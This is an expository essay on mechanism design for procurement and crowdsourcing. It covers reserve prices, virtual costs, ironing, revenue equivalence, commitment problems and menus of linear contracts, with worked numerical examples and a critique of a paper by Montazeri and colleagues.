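The publisher's expected profit is the average of 1 − 2m, counted as zero when the cheaper cost m is above 1/2. Compared with the planner's rule, the reserve changes nothing in the quarter of cases where both costs are below 1/2. In the half of cases where only one cost is below 1/2, the publisher pays the winner 1/2 instead of the loser's cost, which averages 3/4, so it saves 1/4 on average. In the remaining quarter, both costs are above 1/2, the task goes undone, and the publisher forgoes an average profit of 1/6. The reserve therefore adds 1/8 and loses 1/24, for a net gain of 1/12. The workers lose 1/6, so welfare falls by the difference, also 1/12, all of it in the cases where the task goes undone.

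The reserve depends on v and the distribution of costs, but not on the number of workers. With n workers and v = 1, the reserve is still 1/2, so the task goes undone only if all n cost more than that, which happens with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The reserve is v/2, so it rises with the value of the task. With two workers and v = 1.5, it is 0.75 and the task goes undone one time in sixteen. At v = 2 it reaches 1, the highest possible cost, and no longer rules anyone out. Both designers then always hire the cheaper worker and pay the other's cost, which leaves the publisher 4/3 on average and the workers 1/3 between them. The publisher would still earn more if it could see the costs, but it would gain nothing by lowering the reserve.

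That agreement requires workers whose costs have the same distribution. Suppose v = 2, worker 1's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and worker 2's between 0.4 and 1.4. For a uniform distribution that starts at s, the virtual cost is 2c − s, so worker 1's is 2c and worker 2's is 2c − 0.4. If the costs turn out to be 0.5 and 0.6, the virtual costs are 1.0 and 0.8, and the publisher hires worker 2 despite the higher cost. It pays 0.7, when it could have hired worker 1 for 0.6. In exchange, the bias against worker 1, the stronger competitor, keeps it from asking for too much when its cost is very low. At costs of 0.3 and 0.6, worker 1 wins and receives only 0.4, because it would have lost with any higher report. Myerson found the corresponding bias in selling, against bidders who might have very high values.

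An agent's type can consist of more than one number. Alaei and colleagues consider a bridge worth 1 that a contractor can build with either of two technologies, each with its own uniformly distributed cost. The reserve falls to 1 − √(1/3), about 0.42, and the winner picks the technology. Because the contractor can choose the cheaper technology, a low offer is more likely to be accepted. This result depends on the distribution of values or costs. For example, when a seller's customers value each of two versions of a good at between 5 and 6, the best scheme involves selling lotteries.

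*Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents* (Luo, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies crowdsourcing in which a principal pays people for forecasts without knowing each person's cost of gathering information. If that cost rises in proportion to effort, the principal does best to hire only the person who reports the lowest cost.

If a publisher is wrong about F, it will set the wrong reserve and earn less, but honesty is still each worker's best choice.

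### A project that needs both workers

The same rule covers tasks that need several people. Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2019), in *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue*, state it for any limit on who can be served together. If value distributions are regular, the seller picks the feasible group with the highest total virtual value. A publisher picks the group that maximises the value of the work minus its members' virtual costs.

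The publisher goes ahead with the earlier project, which is worth 1 and needs both workers, if 2c₁ + 2c₂ is at most 1, that is, if the costs sum to 1/2 or less. Costs of 0.1 and 0.2 meet this condition. Each worker is paid the highest cost at which the project would still have gone ahead, given the other's cost. Worker 1 therefore receives 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3 and worker 2 receives 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the publisher keeps 0.3. The planner's Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments to the same two workers totalled 1.7.

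Whenever the project goes ahead, the payments sum to 1 − c₁ − c₂, so the publisher never makes a loss. It avoids losses by going ahead only one time in eight, which creates an average surplus of 1/12. The publisher keeps half of this and the two workers together get the other half. The planner with a subsidy goes ahead half the time and creates an average surplus of 1/6, while the planner that must balance its budget creates 9/64. Hidden information does far more damage here than in the one-task auction, because no second worker can replace an expensive one.

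### Ironing

So far virtual cost has risen with cost, but it can also fall. If costs are sparse up to some point and dense beyond it, f jumps up there and F/f drops, so a worker with a higher cost can have a lower virtual cost. The publisher would like to favour that worker, but doing so would violate the first inequality.

Bulow and Roberts give a numerical example about a seller, which can be adapted to a publisher hiring 20 workers from a pool of 100. The q-th cheapest worker has a cost of 2q up to the twentieth and 30 + q/2 after that, so costs rise quickly to 40 and then more slowly to 80. To attract 20 workers with a single wage, the publisher must offer each of them 40, for a total of 800.

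Near the twentieth worker, one more hire at a single wage adds about 80 to the bill. Just past that point the increase drops to 50, and then it climbs again. The publisher would like to skip workers 16 to 20 and hire some of the workers after them. Since it cannot give the later workers a better chance of a job than workers 16 to 20, the best it can do is give everyone from 16 to 30 the same chance. It offers sure jobs at 35 and fills the remaining five places by lottery at 45. Worker 15, whose cost is 30, gains 5 from a sure job and an average of 5 from a one-in-three chance of a job at 45. Workers with lower costs prefer the sure job, and workers 16 to 30 enter the lottery. The bill is 15·35 + 5·45 = 750.

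This is called ironing because it flattens part of the graph. Between workers 15 and 30, the cost of another hire rises, falls and rises again, so the publisher replaces that stretch with a flat line at its average, 60. When two workers from this pool compete for one task worth more than 60, and both have costs between 30 and 45, their ironed virtual costs tie. The publisher tosses a coin and pays the winner 45, so half the time the worker with the higher cost gets the task. Any other tie-break that ignores the costs would work as well, such as alphabetical order, which Bulow and Roberts suggest.

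The publisher recovers the cost of the coin toss when one worker is much cheaper than the other. If their costs are 20 and 42, the publisher pays the cheaper worker 37.5, instead of the 42 that a second-price auction would pay. The 37.5 is enough to stop a worker with a cost of 30 from preferring the coin toss.

Loertscher and Muir (2021), in *Wage dispersion, minimum wages and involuntary unemployment*, apply this to a single employer. When the supply of labour is uneven, the employer minimises its wage bill by offering guaranteed jobs at a low wage and rationed jobs at a high wage, so some people who would gladly work at the high wage stay unemployed. Loertscher and Muir argue that such unevenness could easily arise, for instance where a rising wage begins to draw in people from another region who must pay a fixed cost to move. In their model, a planner could undo some of the rationing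 by setting a minimum wage slightly above the lower wage, which raises employment and reduces involuntary unemployment.

Quality can have a similar effect. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) considers a buyer who worries that the cheapest seller will do the worst work. If the worry is mild, the second-price auction with a reserve remains optimal. If it is severe, the buyer should choose a seller at random instead of using competitive bidding. In some cases between these, the best auction has both a reserve and a floor price.

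### Why the form of the auction does not matter

The formula for U(c) has no term for the bidding format, so average payments depend only on who wins and on what the worst-placed type earns. This result, known as revenue equivalence, lets a publisher decide whom to hire separately from how to run the contest.

Suppose, for example, that the publisher pays each winner its own bid and rejects bids above 1/2. A worker with cost 0.3 then asks for about 0.47, compared with 0.65 without the cap. It wins 70% of the time and receives about 0.47 when it wins, which matches its chance of winning and average payment in the second-price version. The publisher's expected profit is 5/12 in both versions. Bulow and Roberts extend the argument to auctions in which every bidder pays its bid, win or lose.

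If the workers differ in advance, the equivalence usually breaks down, because the two formats no longer hire the same people. In a first-price contest the worker with the stronger position pads their bid more, and may lose to a rival with higher costs. Calculating the exact padding is hard. According to Hartline and colleagues, Vickrey posed the problem in 1961 for two bidders with values spread evenly over different ranges, and nobody solved it until 2012. Reasoning only from best responses, they show that a seller's first-price auction with a suitable reserve for each bidder earns at least about 32% of the best possible revenue, provided that virtual values are regular. This is a worst-case guarantee, so we can infer little from it about how the auction typically performs.

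Independence of the workers' costs matters even more. Myerson gives an example with correlated types in which the seller captures everything, and it carries over to buying. A task is worth 110, and each of two workers has a cost of 10 or 100. A third of the time both are cheap, a third of the time both are expensive, and otherwise there is one of each. The publisher uses these terms:

- If both report 10, one of them does the task for 10.
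- If only one reports 10, it does the task for 10 and the other worker pays a penalty of 30.
- If both report 100, one does the task for 115 and the other receives 15 for doing nothing.

A worker whose cost is 100 knows that its rival is probably expensive too. It gains 15 with probability 2/3 and loses 30 with probability 1/3, so it breaks even on average. A cheap worker that claims to be expensive probably has a cheap rival. It pays 30 with probability 2/3 and otherwise gains 60 on average, so its expected gain from lying is also zero. The task always goes to a worker with the lowest cost, and the publisher keeps the entire surplus, 70 on average, so these terms remove the conflict between profit and welfare.

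Few publishers could use such a scheme. It fines workers based on their rival's report, so it requires workers who are indifferent to risk and will pay the fines. The publisher must also know exactly how the workers' costs are related. The scheme also has a second equilibrium, in which both workers always claim high costs.

### Keeping to the reserve

When the workers' costs are 0.6 and 0.8, the publisher refuses a worker that would do a task worth 1 for 0.6. In a direct mechanism, the worker has even reported that cost to the publisher. The obvious next step is to make another offer, but Bulow and Roberts explicitly assume that the seller can promise not to hold a second auction when the first one fails.

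Without the promise to stick to its offer, the publisher has trouble maintaining the reserve. Suppose it offers one worker 1/2. If the worker refuses, the publisher concludes that the cost is between 1/2 and 1, and its best next offer is 3/4. But a worker with a cost of 0.4 that expects this gains 0.1 by accepting now and 0.35 by waiting, so it waits unless it is very impatient. The publisher then learns much less from a refusal, and has to open with a higher offer to get any acceptances.

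*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the profit of a seller that cannot commit to one price and whose customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 200 rounds and a discount of 1% per round, the seller earns 0.058, compared with 0.25 if it could commit. Its price starts at 0.115 and falls to almost zero. The case of a publisher with one worker and a task worth 1 mirrors this, so the publisher would first offer 0.885 instead of 0.5 and end by offering nearly the full value of the task.

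Competition between workers limits how much profit the publisher loses when it cannot commit to its offer. McAfee and Vincent (1997), in *Sequentially Optimal Auctions*, study a seller that can set a reserve but cannot commit to keeping an unsold item off the market. As the wait between auctions shrinks, the seller's revenue falls to that of a single auction with no reserve. For two workers and v = 1, this would cut the publisher's profit from 5/12 to 1/3, its profit under the planner's rule. Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Auctions with Limited Commitment*, find that with three or more bidders, a seller that can revise its reserve very quickly does best to hold an efficient auction at once. For many distributions, two bidders are enough. Otherwise the seller may do better to lower the reserve gradually, which for a publisher means raising its offer.

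So a publisher that cannot commit to its offers may end up hiring the way a planner would, which benefits workers and raises total welfare. The planner doesn't need to commit, because it never turns down a hire that it would later want to make. A real publisher's ability to commit probably depends on the task. If a job is worthless after tonight, the publisher has no time to make a second offer, so its first is final. A firm that posts thousands of similar jobs has a reason to refuse a profitable hire today, since workers who saw it raise its offer would hold out for more on the other jobs.

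Some platforms keep the reserve secret and send the parties to negotiate when the bidding falls short of it. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) proves that a seller can earn as much this way as with an announced, binding reserve. Bidders have no reason to change their bids, since the secret reserve does not set the price. But the proof assumes that when only the top bidder values the item above the reserve, the negotiation ends exactly at the reserve. A seller known to be eager to close would be unlikely to get that price, so the assumption requires much of the commitment that the secret reserve was supposed to replace. The paper then relaxes this assumption and bounds the resulting reserve.

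A publisher can also cheat before the contest ends. In a sealed second-price contest, only the publisher sees the reports, so it could invent a lower rival report and pay the winner less. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) studies sellers who have private costs and can manipulate the reserve and the timing during the auction. Of the auctions it considers, only the English auction, with its open rising bids, still delivers the best outcome credibly. The equivalent for a publisher is to start the pay at its reserve and lower it openly until one worker is left.

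## What changes when agents decide for themselves how much work to do?

In the auctions above, a worker either did the task or left it undone. In many tasks, the agent instead decides how much to do. A driver chooses how often to send traffic readings, and a hospital chooses how many records to contribute to a shared model. The publisher can see the amount afterwards and pay for it, but cannot dictate it. Montazeri and colleagues designed their mechanism for this situation.

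In their model, an agent that does an amount x of work gains

θπ(x) − px

before any payment. Here π(x) is what the agent itself gets out of the work, such as a better traffic map, and its type θ is how much it cares about that. Each unit of work costs the agent p. The publisher gets g(x) from the same work. Both π and g rise with x, but more and more slowly. Only the agent knows θ, while the publisher knows how the types are distributed. A high type is good news for the publisher, so the worst-placed agent is now the one with the lowest θ.

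The agent announces a type θ̂, true or false, and chooses x. The publisher then pays

α(θ̂)·x + β(θ̂).

The first term is a piece rate and the second is a fixed sum, which acts as an entry fee if it is negative. Announcing a type therefore amounts to picking one contract from a menu. As an example, suppose π(x) = 2√x, g(x) = 6√x and p = 10, with types spread evenly between 4 and 6.

### One rate for everyone

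Whatever its contract, an agent keeps working until a little more work would gain it nothing, which happens when

θπ′(x) = p − α.

In the example, this gives √x = θ/(10 − α), so an agent with a higher type θ or a higher rate α does more work. Agents benefit from the work themselves, so even without payment an agent of type 4 would do 0.16 units and an agent of type 6 would do 0.36.

The simplest scheme offers everyone the same rate, whatever their type, with no fixed sum. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to its terms knowing only how the followers' types are distributed, and the followers then respond. *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a platform that collects readings from people's phones. Users gain more when their friends take part, and a user's type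 is the number of people who influence them and the number they influence. The platform cannot see these ties, so it offers everyone the same reward per unit, calculated from the average number of ties and how much that number varies. In the paper's simulations, a platform that knows each user's ties earns more, because it can pay influential users more and easily influenced users less. The advantage shrinks as users become more alike.

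Montazeri and colleagues object that such schemes pay every agent on the same terms and assume that agents will participate. Participation is a constraint only when the publisher charges a fixed fee. Without a fee, an agent that chooses how much work to do can always avoid a loss by doing very little. In the model of Nie and colleagues, a user who chooses to do x units gains x²/2.

The complaint about uniform terms is stronger. In the example, the publisher's best single rate is about 0.84, which earns it 3.02 on average, compared with 3.00 if it paid nothing and the agents worked anyway. A higher rate brings in more work, but the publisher must also pay it on the work agents would have done regardless.

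### Contracts that fix the amount

A publisher can do better by asking agents for their types and then assigning the work. Montazeri, Rokhforoz and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism in the Sponsored Content Market with Network Effects*, study a content provider that earns advertising revenue when people watch. Each user reports how much friends' viewing adds to their own enjoyment, and the provider then sets each user's amount of viewing and reward.

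The amounts depend on everyone's reports, so a single false report can greatly reduce the provider's utility. In a simulated network of five users, that utility is 83.37 if all are honest, 64.93 if a user with only one link misreports, and 27.23 if the user linked to all the others does. The mechanism gives users no reason to lie, but it assumes that a provider can tell people how much to watch. The paper ends by proposing a scheme in which users choose their own amounts and the provider sets only the reward.

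The menu of rates and fixed sums lets agents choose x, as in the Stackelberg scheme, and still elicits truthful reports, as in the contracts that assign the work.

### Deriving the best menu

If the lowest type is willing to join, every type is. Let U(θ) be the utility of an honest agent of type θ. If its type were slightly higher and it kept the same contract, its utility would rise at the rate π(x). It would also change x a little, but this has no first-order effect on its utility because x was already its best choice. So any agent could announce the lowest type and do at least as well as an agent of that type.

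Cutting β by the same amount for everybody doesn't affect which contract an agent prefers, so the publisher can cut it until the lowest type gains nothing.

The rate must also not fall as the type rises, or some agents would misreport their type. A small increase in the rate is worth that increase times x to an agent, so agents that do more work gain more from it. Suppose the contract meant for type 6 had a lower rate than the one meant for type 4, but a better fixed sum. If the fixed sum were enough to compensate type 6 for the lower rate, it would more than compensate type 4, which does less work and so loses less from the lower rate. Type 4 would then claim to be type 6. If the fixed sum were not enough, type 6 would claim to be type 4.

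Montazeri and colleagues prove that a rate that never falls is also sufficient for honesty, if the fixed sums are right. Since the lowest type, θ₀, gains nothing and utility rises at the rate π(x), an honest agent's utility must be

U(θ) = ∫ π(x(s)) ds, with s running from θ₀ to θ.

Before the fixed sum, the contract gives the agent θπ(x) − (p − α)x. The fixed sum makes up the difference:

β(θ) = U(θ) − θπ(x) + (p − α)x.

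Once the publisher has chosen the rates, it has no freedom left over the fixed sums. Its profit from an agent is the welfare the work creates minus the agent's utility, g(x) + θπ(x) − px − U(θ). In the average of U, the term π(x(s)) counts once for every type above s. So the average of U equals the average of π(x)/h(θ), where

h(θ) = f(θ)/(1 − F(θ))

is the hazard rate, the density of agents at θ relative to the share of agents above it. The publisher's problem is now to choose rates that never fall with type and that maximise the average of

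g(x) + θπ(x) − px − π(x)/h(θ).

The honesty constraints, one for every pair of true and announced types, reduce to the single condition on the rates. The publisher treats an agent of type θ as if its type were θ − 1/h(θ), the counterpart of the virtual cost in an auction.

If the best rate for each type taken separately already rises with type, the publisher can simply use those rates. For each type, the best x satisfies

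g′(x) + θπ′(x) − p − π′(x)/h(θ) = 0.

The agent's own choice of x means that θπ′(x) − p = −α. Substituting this gives the piece rate:

α = g′(x) − π′(x)/h(θ).

A planner has no rent to subtract, so it sets the rate α = g′(x). This rate pays the agent the full value of the last unit of work, which the agent then weighs against its own costs and benefits exactly as the planner would.

### Why only the highest type does the efficient amount

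The gap between the two rates is π′(x)/h(θ), which is zero only for the highest type. As in the auctions, the publisher weighs extra work from one type against the rent it must then leave to every better-placed type. No type is above type 6, so the publisher has no reason to hold back that type's work.

Mussa and Rosen's monopolist likewise cuts quality for everyone except its keenest buyers.

*Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) extends the trade-off to products of any kind, as long as higher types value every product more. Two properties of a product matter: the surplus it creates and the elasticity of demand for it. When demand is inelastic, the proportional differences between buyers' values are large, and the seller has to leave buyers more rent per unit of surplus. In one example, a product varies in functionality and design. Better functionality raises every buyer's value and narrows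 the proportional differences, so the seller gives everyone full functionality. Better design also raises values but widens those differences, so the seller offers versions that differ in design. By the same logic, a publisher whose tasks have several features should hold back only those that widen the proportional differences between types' values.

Efficiency at the top can also disappear when agents affect each other. In the sponsored-content model of Montazeri and colleagues, suppose two linked users have types drawn evenly from between 1 and 2, and the other parameters have the values from the paper's case study. If the users' types are 2 and 1.5, the provider assigns each 0.35 units of viewing, while a planner would choose 0.40. The first user has the highest possible type but still gets too little, because more viewing by that user would make viewing more enjoyable for the second and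 so raise the rent the provider must leave to users above type 1.5.

### The menu in numbers

If types are spread evenly between 4 and 6, then 1/h(θ) = 6 − θ. The publisher induces √x = (2θ − 3)/10, and the planner induces √x = (3 + θ)/10. The publisher's rate is 10(θ − 3)/(2θ − 3), which rises with type as it should. Its fixed sum is −(3θ + 8)/10.

| Type θ | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work x, publisher | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
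| Work x, planner | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Rate α, publisher | 2.00 | 2.86 | 3.33 |
| Rate α, planner | 4.29 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| Fixed sum β, publisher | −2.0 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Publisher's total payment | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent's gain, publisher's menu | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

An agent of type 5 gains 1.2 by reporting its type honestly. It would gain 1.15 by claiming to be type 6 and about 1.13 by claiming to be type 4, even if it then chose the best x for the contract it received.

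The publisher's average profit is 5.03. Average welfare is 6.30, compared with 6.43 under the planner. A little more work from type 5 would add 1.43 per unit to welfare, but it would add the same amount to the rents of higher types, so the publisher does not induce more.

The menu looks like a large improvement over the single rate of 0.84, which left the publisher with 3.02, but it both adds a fixed fee and varies the terms with type. To separate these two changes, suppose the publisher offers everyone the same rate of about 2.90 and the same fee of 2.25, which is the most type 4 is willing to pay.

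| Scheme | Average profit | Agents' average gain | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, no fee | 3.02 | 2.77 | 5.79 |
| One rate, one fee | 5.02 | 1.31 | 6.34 |
| Publisher's menu | 5.03 | 1.27 | 6.30 |
| Planner's amounts, with type 4 gaining nothing | 4.90 | 1.53 | 6.43 |

Nearly all of the extra profit comes from the fee. Without a fee, the publisher earns only the gap between the value of the work and the rate it pays, so it keeps the rate low and agents do too little. With a fee, it can raise the rate, get more work done and recover the money through the fee, which increases both profit and welfare. Asking the agents for their types adds about 0.01 to profit and lowers welfare slightly.

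The menu adds so little because the types are close together. If they were spread evenly between 4 and 8, the best single rate and fee would earn 5.34 and the best menu 5.43. The gap can be much larger if the publisher also cannot see what agents do. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some such problems, the ratio of the best menu's earnings to the best single contract's grows at least in proportion to the number of actions the agent can take.

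### The original simulation

Montazeri and colleagues solve their reduced problem using optimal control, a technique for steering a quantity along a path. The type takes the place of time, and the publisher steers the rate α by choosing its slope, which can't be negative. Their algorithm starts from a guess for the slope and improves it in small steps. The algorithm isn't needed in the example above, because the best rates for each type separately already rise with type.

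They test the algorithm on types spread evenly between 4 and 6 with p = 10, and the rates settle after about 300 rounds. They calculate what agents of types 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 would gain from various announcements, and each gains most by being honest. They describe an honest agent's utility as positive, although by their own result the lowest type gains zero. They do not compare the publisher's profit with the profit from a single rate, or welfare with the planner's, so their simulation does not show how much the menu is worth.

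It is also hard to reproduce exactly. The paper gives no value for z₂, a coefficient in its printed formula for π, and it sets another coefficient, q₂, to 3 but uses it in neither π nor g. Its formula for the agent's best response fits z₂ = 1. If q₂ is the missing coefficient of g, the functions are those used above, π = 2√x and g = 6√x. The printed formula for g gives 2√x instead, which would make the publisher's best rate negative for types below 5, so those agents would pay for each unit of work they did. The algorithm also needs the rate for the lowest type as an input, which the paper does not state.

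### When a menu of straight lines is not enough

Montazeri and colleagues' claim that a menu of linear contracts can maximise the publisher's profit holds as long as the best rates rise with type, but the planner's rates in the table fall from 4.29 to 3.33.

Suppose the planner nevertheless offered these rates, with the fixed sums that the formula for β gives. An honest agent of type 6 would gain 3.2. If it claimed to be type 4, it would get the higher rate, do more work than the planner wanted from anyone, and gain 3.5. If the planner could assign the amounts, the agent would have to do exactly type 4's work after making this claim and would gain only 2.8, so it would be better off being honest. When agents choose their own amounts, they can lie about their type and also do a different amount of work from the one intended for the type they claim.

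If the best payment rule is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, the buyer can replace it with a menu of its tangents, each of which is a linear contract. Each tangent touches the curve at the amount meant for one type and lies below it everywhere else, so an agent cannot gain by moving along the line. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) describes this general condition, which goes back to a 1986 paper by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole on firms with hidden costs.

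In the example, the publisher's payments are convex, because agents that do more work get a higher rate. The planner can get the amounts of work it wants by paying 6√x minus a constant, but this curve bends downwards, so its tangents lie above it. An agent paid along a tangent would get more than the planner intended for every amount except the one where the tangent touches the curve. The planner can still pay everyone according to the curve, without asking for their types. It could also settle for a single rate of about 3.72, which would give average welfare of 6.42.

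A publisher can run into the same problem if the work is valuable enough to it. In the example, its best rates would fall with type if g were larger than 12√x. With g = 14√x, the best menu of linear contracts has a single rate and a single fee and earns 12.232 on average, compared with 12.233 for the best scheme of any form. So linear contracts are not always enough, but with types this close together they lose very little.

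### Agents who could do the task on their own

The paper defines the reward as positive, but in the example the 96% of agents with types below about 5.92 pay the publisher more in fixed fees than they receive for their work. The average net payment to the publisher is 0.83, about a sixth of its profit of 5.03.

The definition also conflicts with the result that the lowest type gains nothing. If the reward were never negative for any amount of work, an agent of type 4 could do 0.16 units and gain at least 1.6, so the publisher could not push its gain down to zero.

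An agent might pay to work if the publisher controls access to the benefits. For example, a hospital may contribute records because it wants to use the finished model, which only the publisher can provide. But agents that can do the task and enjoy its benefits without the publisher would gain θ²/10, which is 1.6 for type 4, 2.5 for type 5 and 3.6 for type 6. Each type would gain more this way than from the publisher's menu, so they would all refuse to join. The viewers in the sponsored-content model may well be in this position, because they pay a mobile operator for their data and nothing in the model stops them from watching without the provider's reward.

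To repair the example, the publisher adds 1.6 to each fixed sum and leaves the rates unchanged. This is enough for every type, because utility under the menu rises with type at the rate (2θ − 3)/5, faster than the gain from working alone, which rises at θ/5. So if type 4 is willing to join, everyone else is too. The agents do the same work as before and welfare is still 6.30, but total payments are now all positive, ranging from 0.1 for type 4 to 1.7 for type 6. Profit drops from 5.03 to 3.43, which is 14% more than the publisher earned with a single rate and no fee, down from 67% more.

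The repair would fail if the outside option rose quickly with type. Evans gives the example of a drug company that sells to the Australian government but could sell privately. The lower its costs, the more profit it gives up by accepting the government's contract. The buyer must compensate good types for that lost profit, which tempts worse types to pose as good ones. Economists call this a countervailing incentive because it works against the usual temptation to look worse than one is.

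A strong countervailing incentive can reverse the distortion. Suppose that in the example the outside option rises by at least 2.2 for each unit of θ, and that the publisher still wants to hire everyone. The participation constraint that matters is now type 6's. The publisher's best choice becomes √x = (2θ − 1)/10, which is 0.7 for type 4, 0.9 for type 5 and 1.1 for type 6, while the planner would choose 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Everyone except type 4 now works more than the planner would choose, because the heavy workload attached to a high announcement discourages lower types from making it.

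Between these extremes, the result depends on the shape of the outside option. Evans reports that Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 1995 that the buyer gives a range of types the same contract if the outside option is concave in the agent's type, and gives each type its own contract if it is strictly convex. Evans shows that a menu of linear contracts can still achieve the buyer's optimum when the curvature of the outside option meets a certain bound, but not when the outside option is concave.

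## Are indirect mechanisms only for planners?

Montazeri and colleagues present their menu as the first design that maximises the publisher's profit while letting agents decide how much to work and getting them to join and report their types honestly. Their claim to be first depends on their view that earlier indirect mechanisms are suitable for maximising social welfare, "assuming the designer is not a profit maximizer". If that were right, a publisher seeking profit would have to ask agents for their types.

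Indirect mechanisms can also serve a designer that maximises its own payoff. The Bayesian Stackelberg games they criticise are indirect by their own definition, since agents announce nothing and show their preferences only through their decisions, yet the leader maximises its own payoff. The single rate and fee in the earlier example also ask nobody for a type, and that scheme earned 5.02, while their menu earned 5.03.

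### All four combinations

A designer pursuing either profit or social welfare can use a mechanism in which agents report their types or one in which they don't. All four combinations are possible for the task worth 1, with two workers whose costs are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

| | Planner, after welfare | Publisher, after profit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: workers report costs | Lower report wins and earns the other report. Welfare 2/3, profit 1/3 | Same rule, but the pay is never above 1/2. Welfare 7/12, profit 5/12 |
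| Indirect: workers name prices | Lower price wins and earns that price. Welfare 2/3, profit 1/3 | Same rule, but no price above 1/2 can win. Welfare 7/12, profit 5/12 |

The two rows give the same figures, as revenue equivalence implies. In the bottom right cell, a worker with a cost c below 1/2 asks for

1 − ((1 − c)² + 1/4)/(2(1 − c)),

so a worker with no costs asks for 0.375. This is the mirror image of a bidding formula in *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng, 2020).

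Posted payments belong in the same cell. With one worker, offering 1/2 earns the publisher as much as any mechanism could. With two, the publisher can offer the first worker 3/8 and, if refused, offer the second 1/2. This earns 25/64 on average, or 94% of the optimal 5/12, without asking anyone for a report or a bid. For selling, *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) describes Myerson's optimal auction for similar bidders as more or less an eBay auction with a well-chosen opening bid.

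### Replacing the reports with a payment schedule

A publisher can also post a payment for each amount of work and let agents choose, much as a tax table gives the tax on each income. By the taxation principle, such a schedule can do anything a direct mechanism can when there is one agent. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) takes this result from *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems* (Guesnerie and Laffont, 1984).

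The proof starts with a direct mechanism in which an agent that reports type t does an amount x(t) for a payment r(t), and every agent does best by reporting its true type.

1. If two reports lead to the same amount of work, they must also lead to the same payment. Otherwise the type with the smaller payment would make the other report and get more money for the same work.
2. Each amount that some type does therefore has a single payment, R(x). For every other amount, the publisher sets a payment so low that nobody would choose it.
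3. Now let the agent choose x without reporting anything. Choosing x(s) gives it exactly what reporting s gave it before. Reporting t was best for type t, so x(t) is now its best choice.

The work and payments are the same as before, and so are profit and welfare. This requires an agent that is indifferent between two amounts to choose the intended one, but in the example each type has only one best amount. The proof doesn't depend on the designer's goal, so it holds for a publisher as well as for a planner.

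It also covers contracts like those of Montazeri and colleagues, in which the agent announces a type and then chooses an amount. The agent will announce whichever type brings the highest payment for the amount it plans to choose. So it effectively faces one schedule, which gives the highest available payment for each amount.

In their example, as worked out earlier, the publisher's menu leads an agent of type θ to do √x = (2θ − 3)/10 for a total payment of (2θ² − 12θ + 1)/10. The first equation gives θ = 5√x + 3/2, and putting that into the second gives

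R(x) = 5x − 3√x − 1.25.

If the publisher posts this schedule, an agent that joins gains (2θ − 3)√x − 5x − 1.25, which is largest at √x = (2θ − 3)/10. Every type therefore does the same work for the same payment as under the menu, and the publisher again earns 5.03 on average. Agents choose their own amounts of work, and none loses by joining. They can't lie about their types because they don't have to report them.

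The planner can post R(x) = 6√x − k, which pays the agent the full value of its work less a fixed fee k. Type 4 gains 4.9 − k, so it will take part only if k is at most 4.9. At that fee the publisher earns 4.9 whatever the agent's type, as if it had sold the agent the project for that price. Bergemann and colleagues study another indirect mechanism that a designer runs for its own gain, in which a buyer pays a fixed share of what the work is worth to it.

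The same approach works for goals other than profit and welfare. Neoh, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals*, consider a programme that aims to reach as many people as possible with HIV self-tests. Participants recruit their own contacts, and only they know how many they are likely to recruit. Suppose a participant can take up to 10 vouchers and would recruit 2 people with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. If the programme pays 1 per recruit, the participant asks for 8 vouchers, since spare ones cost nothing, and most of them probably go unused. Now suppose the programme also pays 0.25 for each of the 10 vouchers the participant doesn't take. Asking for 2 vouchers then earns 2 + 2 = 4, while asking for 8 earns 2.6 + 0.5 = 3.1 on average, so the participant asks for 2.

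A participant's type here is a probability distribution, but the programme needs only one number from each participant. The menu that recruits the most people can be much more complicated. In one small case it needs four contracts although there are only three possible results, and finding the best menu is computationally hard even when nobody can recruit more than nine people.

### Why a menu of straight lines produces only convex schedules

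When every contract in a menu is a straight line, the agent faces a schedule that follows the highest line at each amount. This schedule is always convex. For any two amounts, the line that is highest at their midpoint pays the average of what it pays at the two ends. The schedule pays at least as much as this line at both ends, so its payment at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of its payments at the ends.

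The publisher's schedule passes this test, since its slope, 5 − 1.5/√x, rises with the amount of work.

The planner's schedule is not convex. Types 4, 5 and 6 should do 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81 units, and with a fee of 4.9 they receive −0.7, −0.1 and 0.5. A straight line from the first point to the last passes through about −0.14 at 0.64 units, so a convex schedule could pay type 5 at most that, about 0.04 too little. A different fee would move all three payments equally, so the gap would remain. Once the amounts are fixed, the honesty constraints determine the payments up to such a shift, so no menu of straight lines, however long, gets the efficient amount from every type.

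### Where the form does matter

The taxation principle assumes a single agent that can find its best option and a designer that keeps its word. If any of these assumptions fails, two mechanisms with the same intended outcome may perform quite differently.

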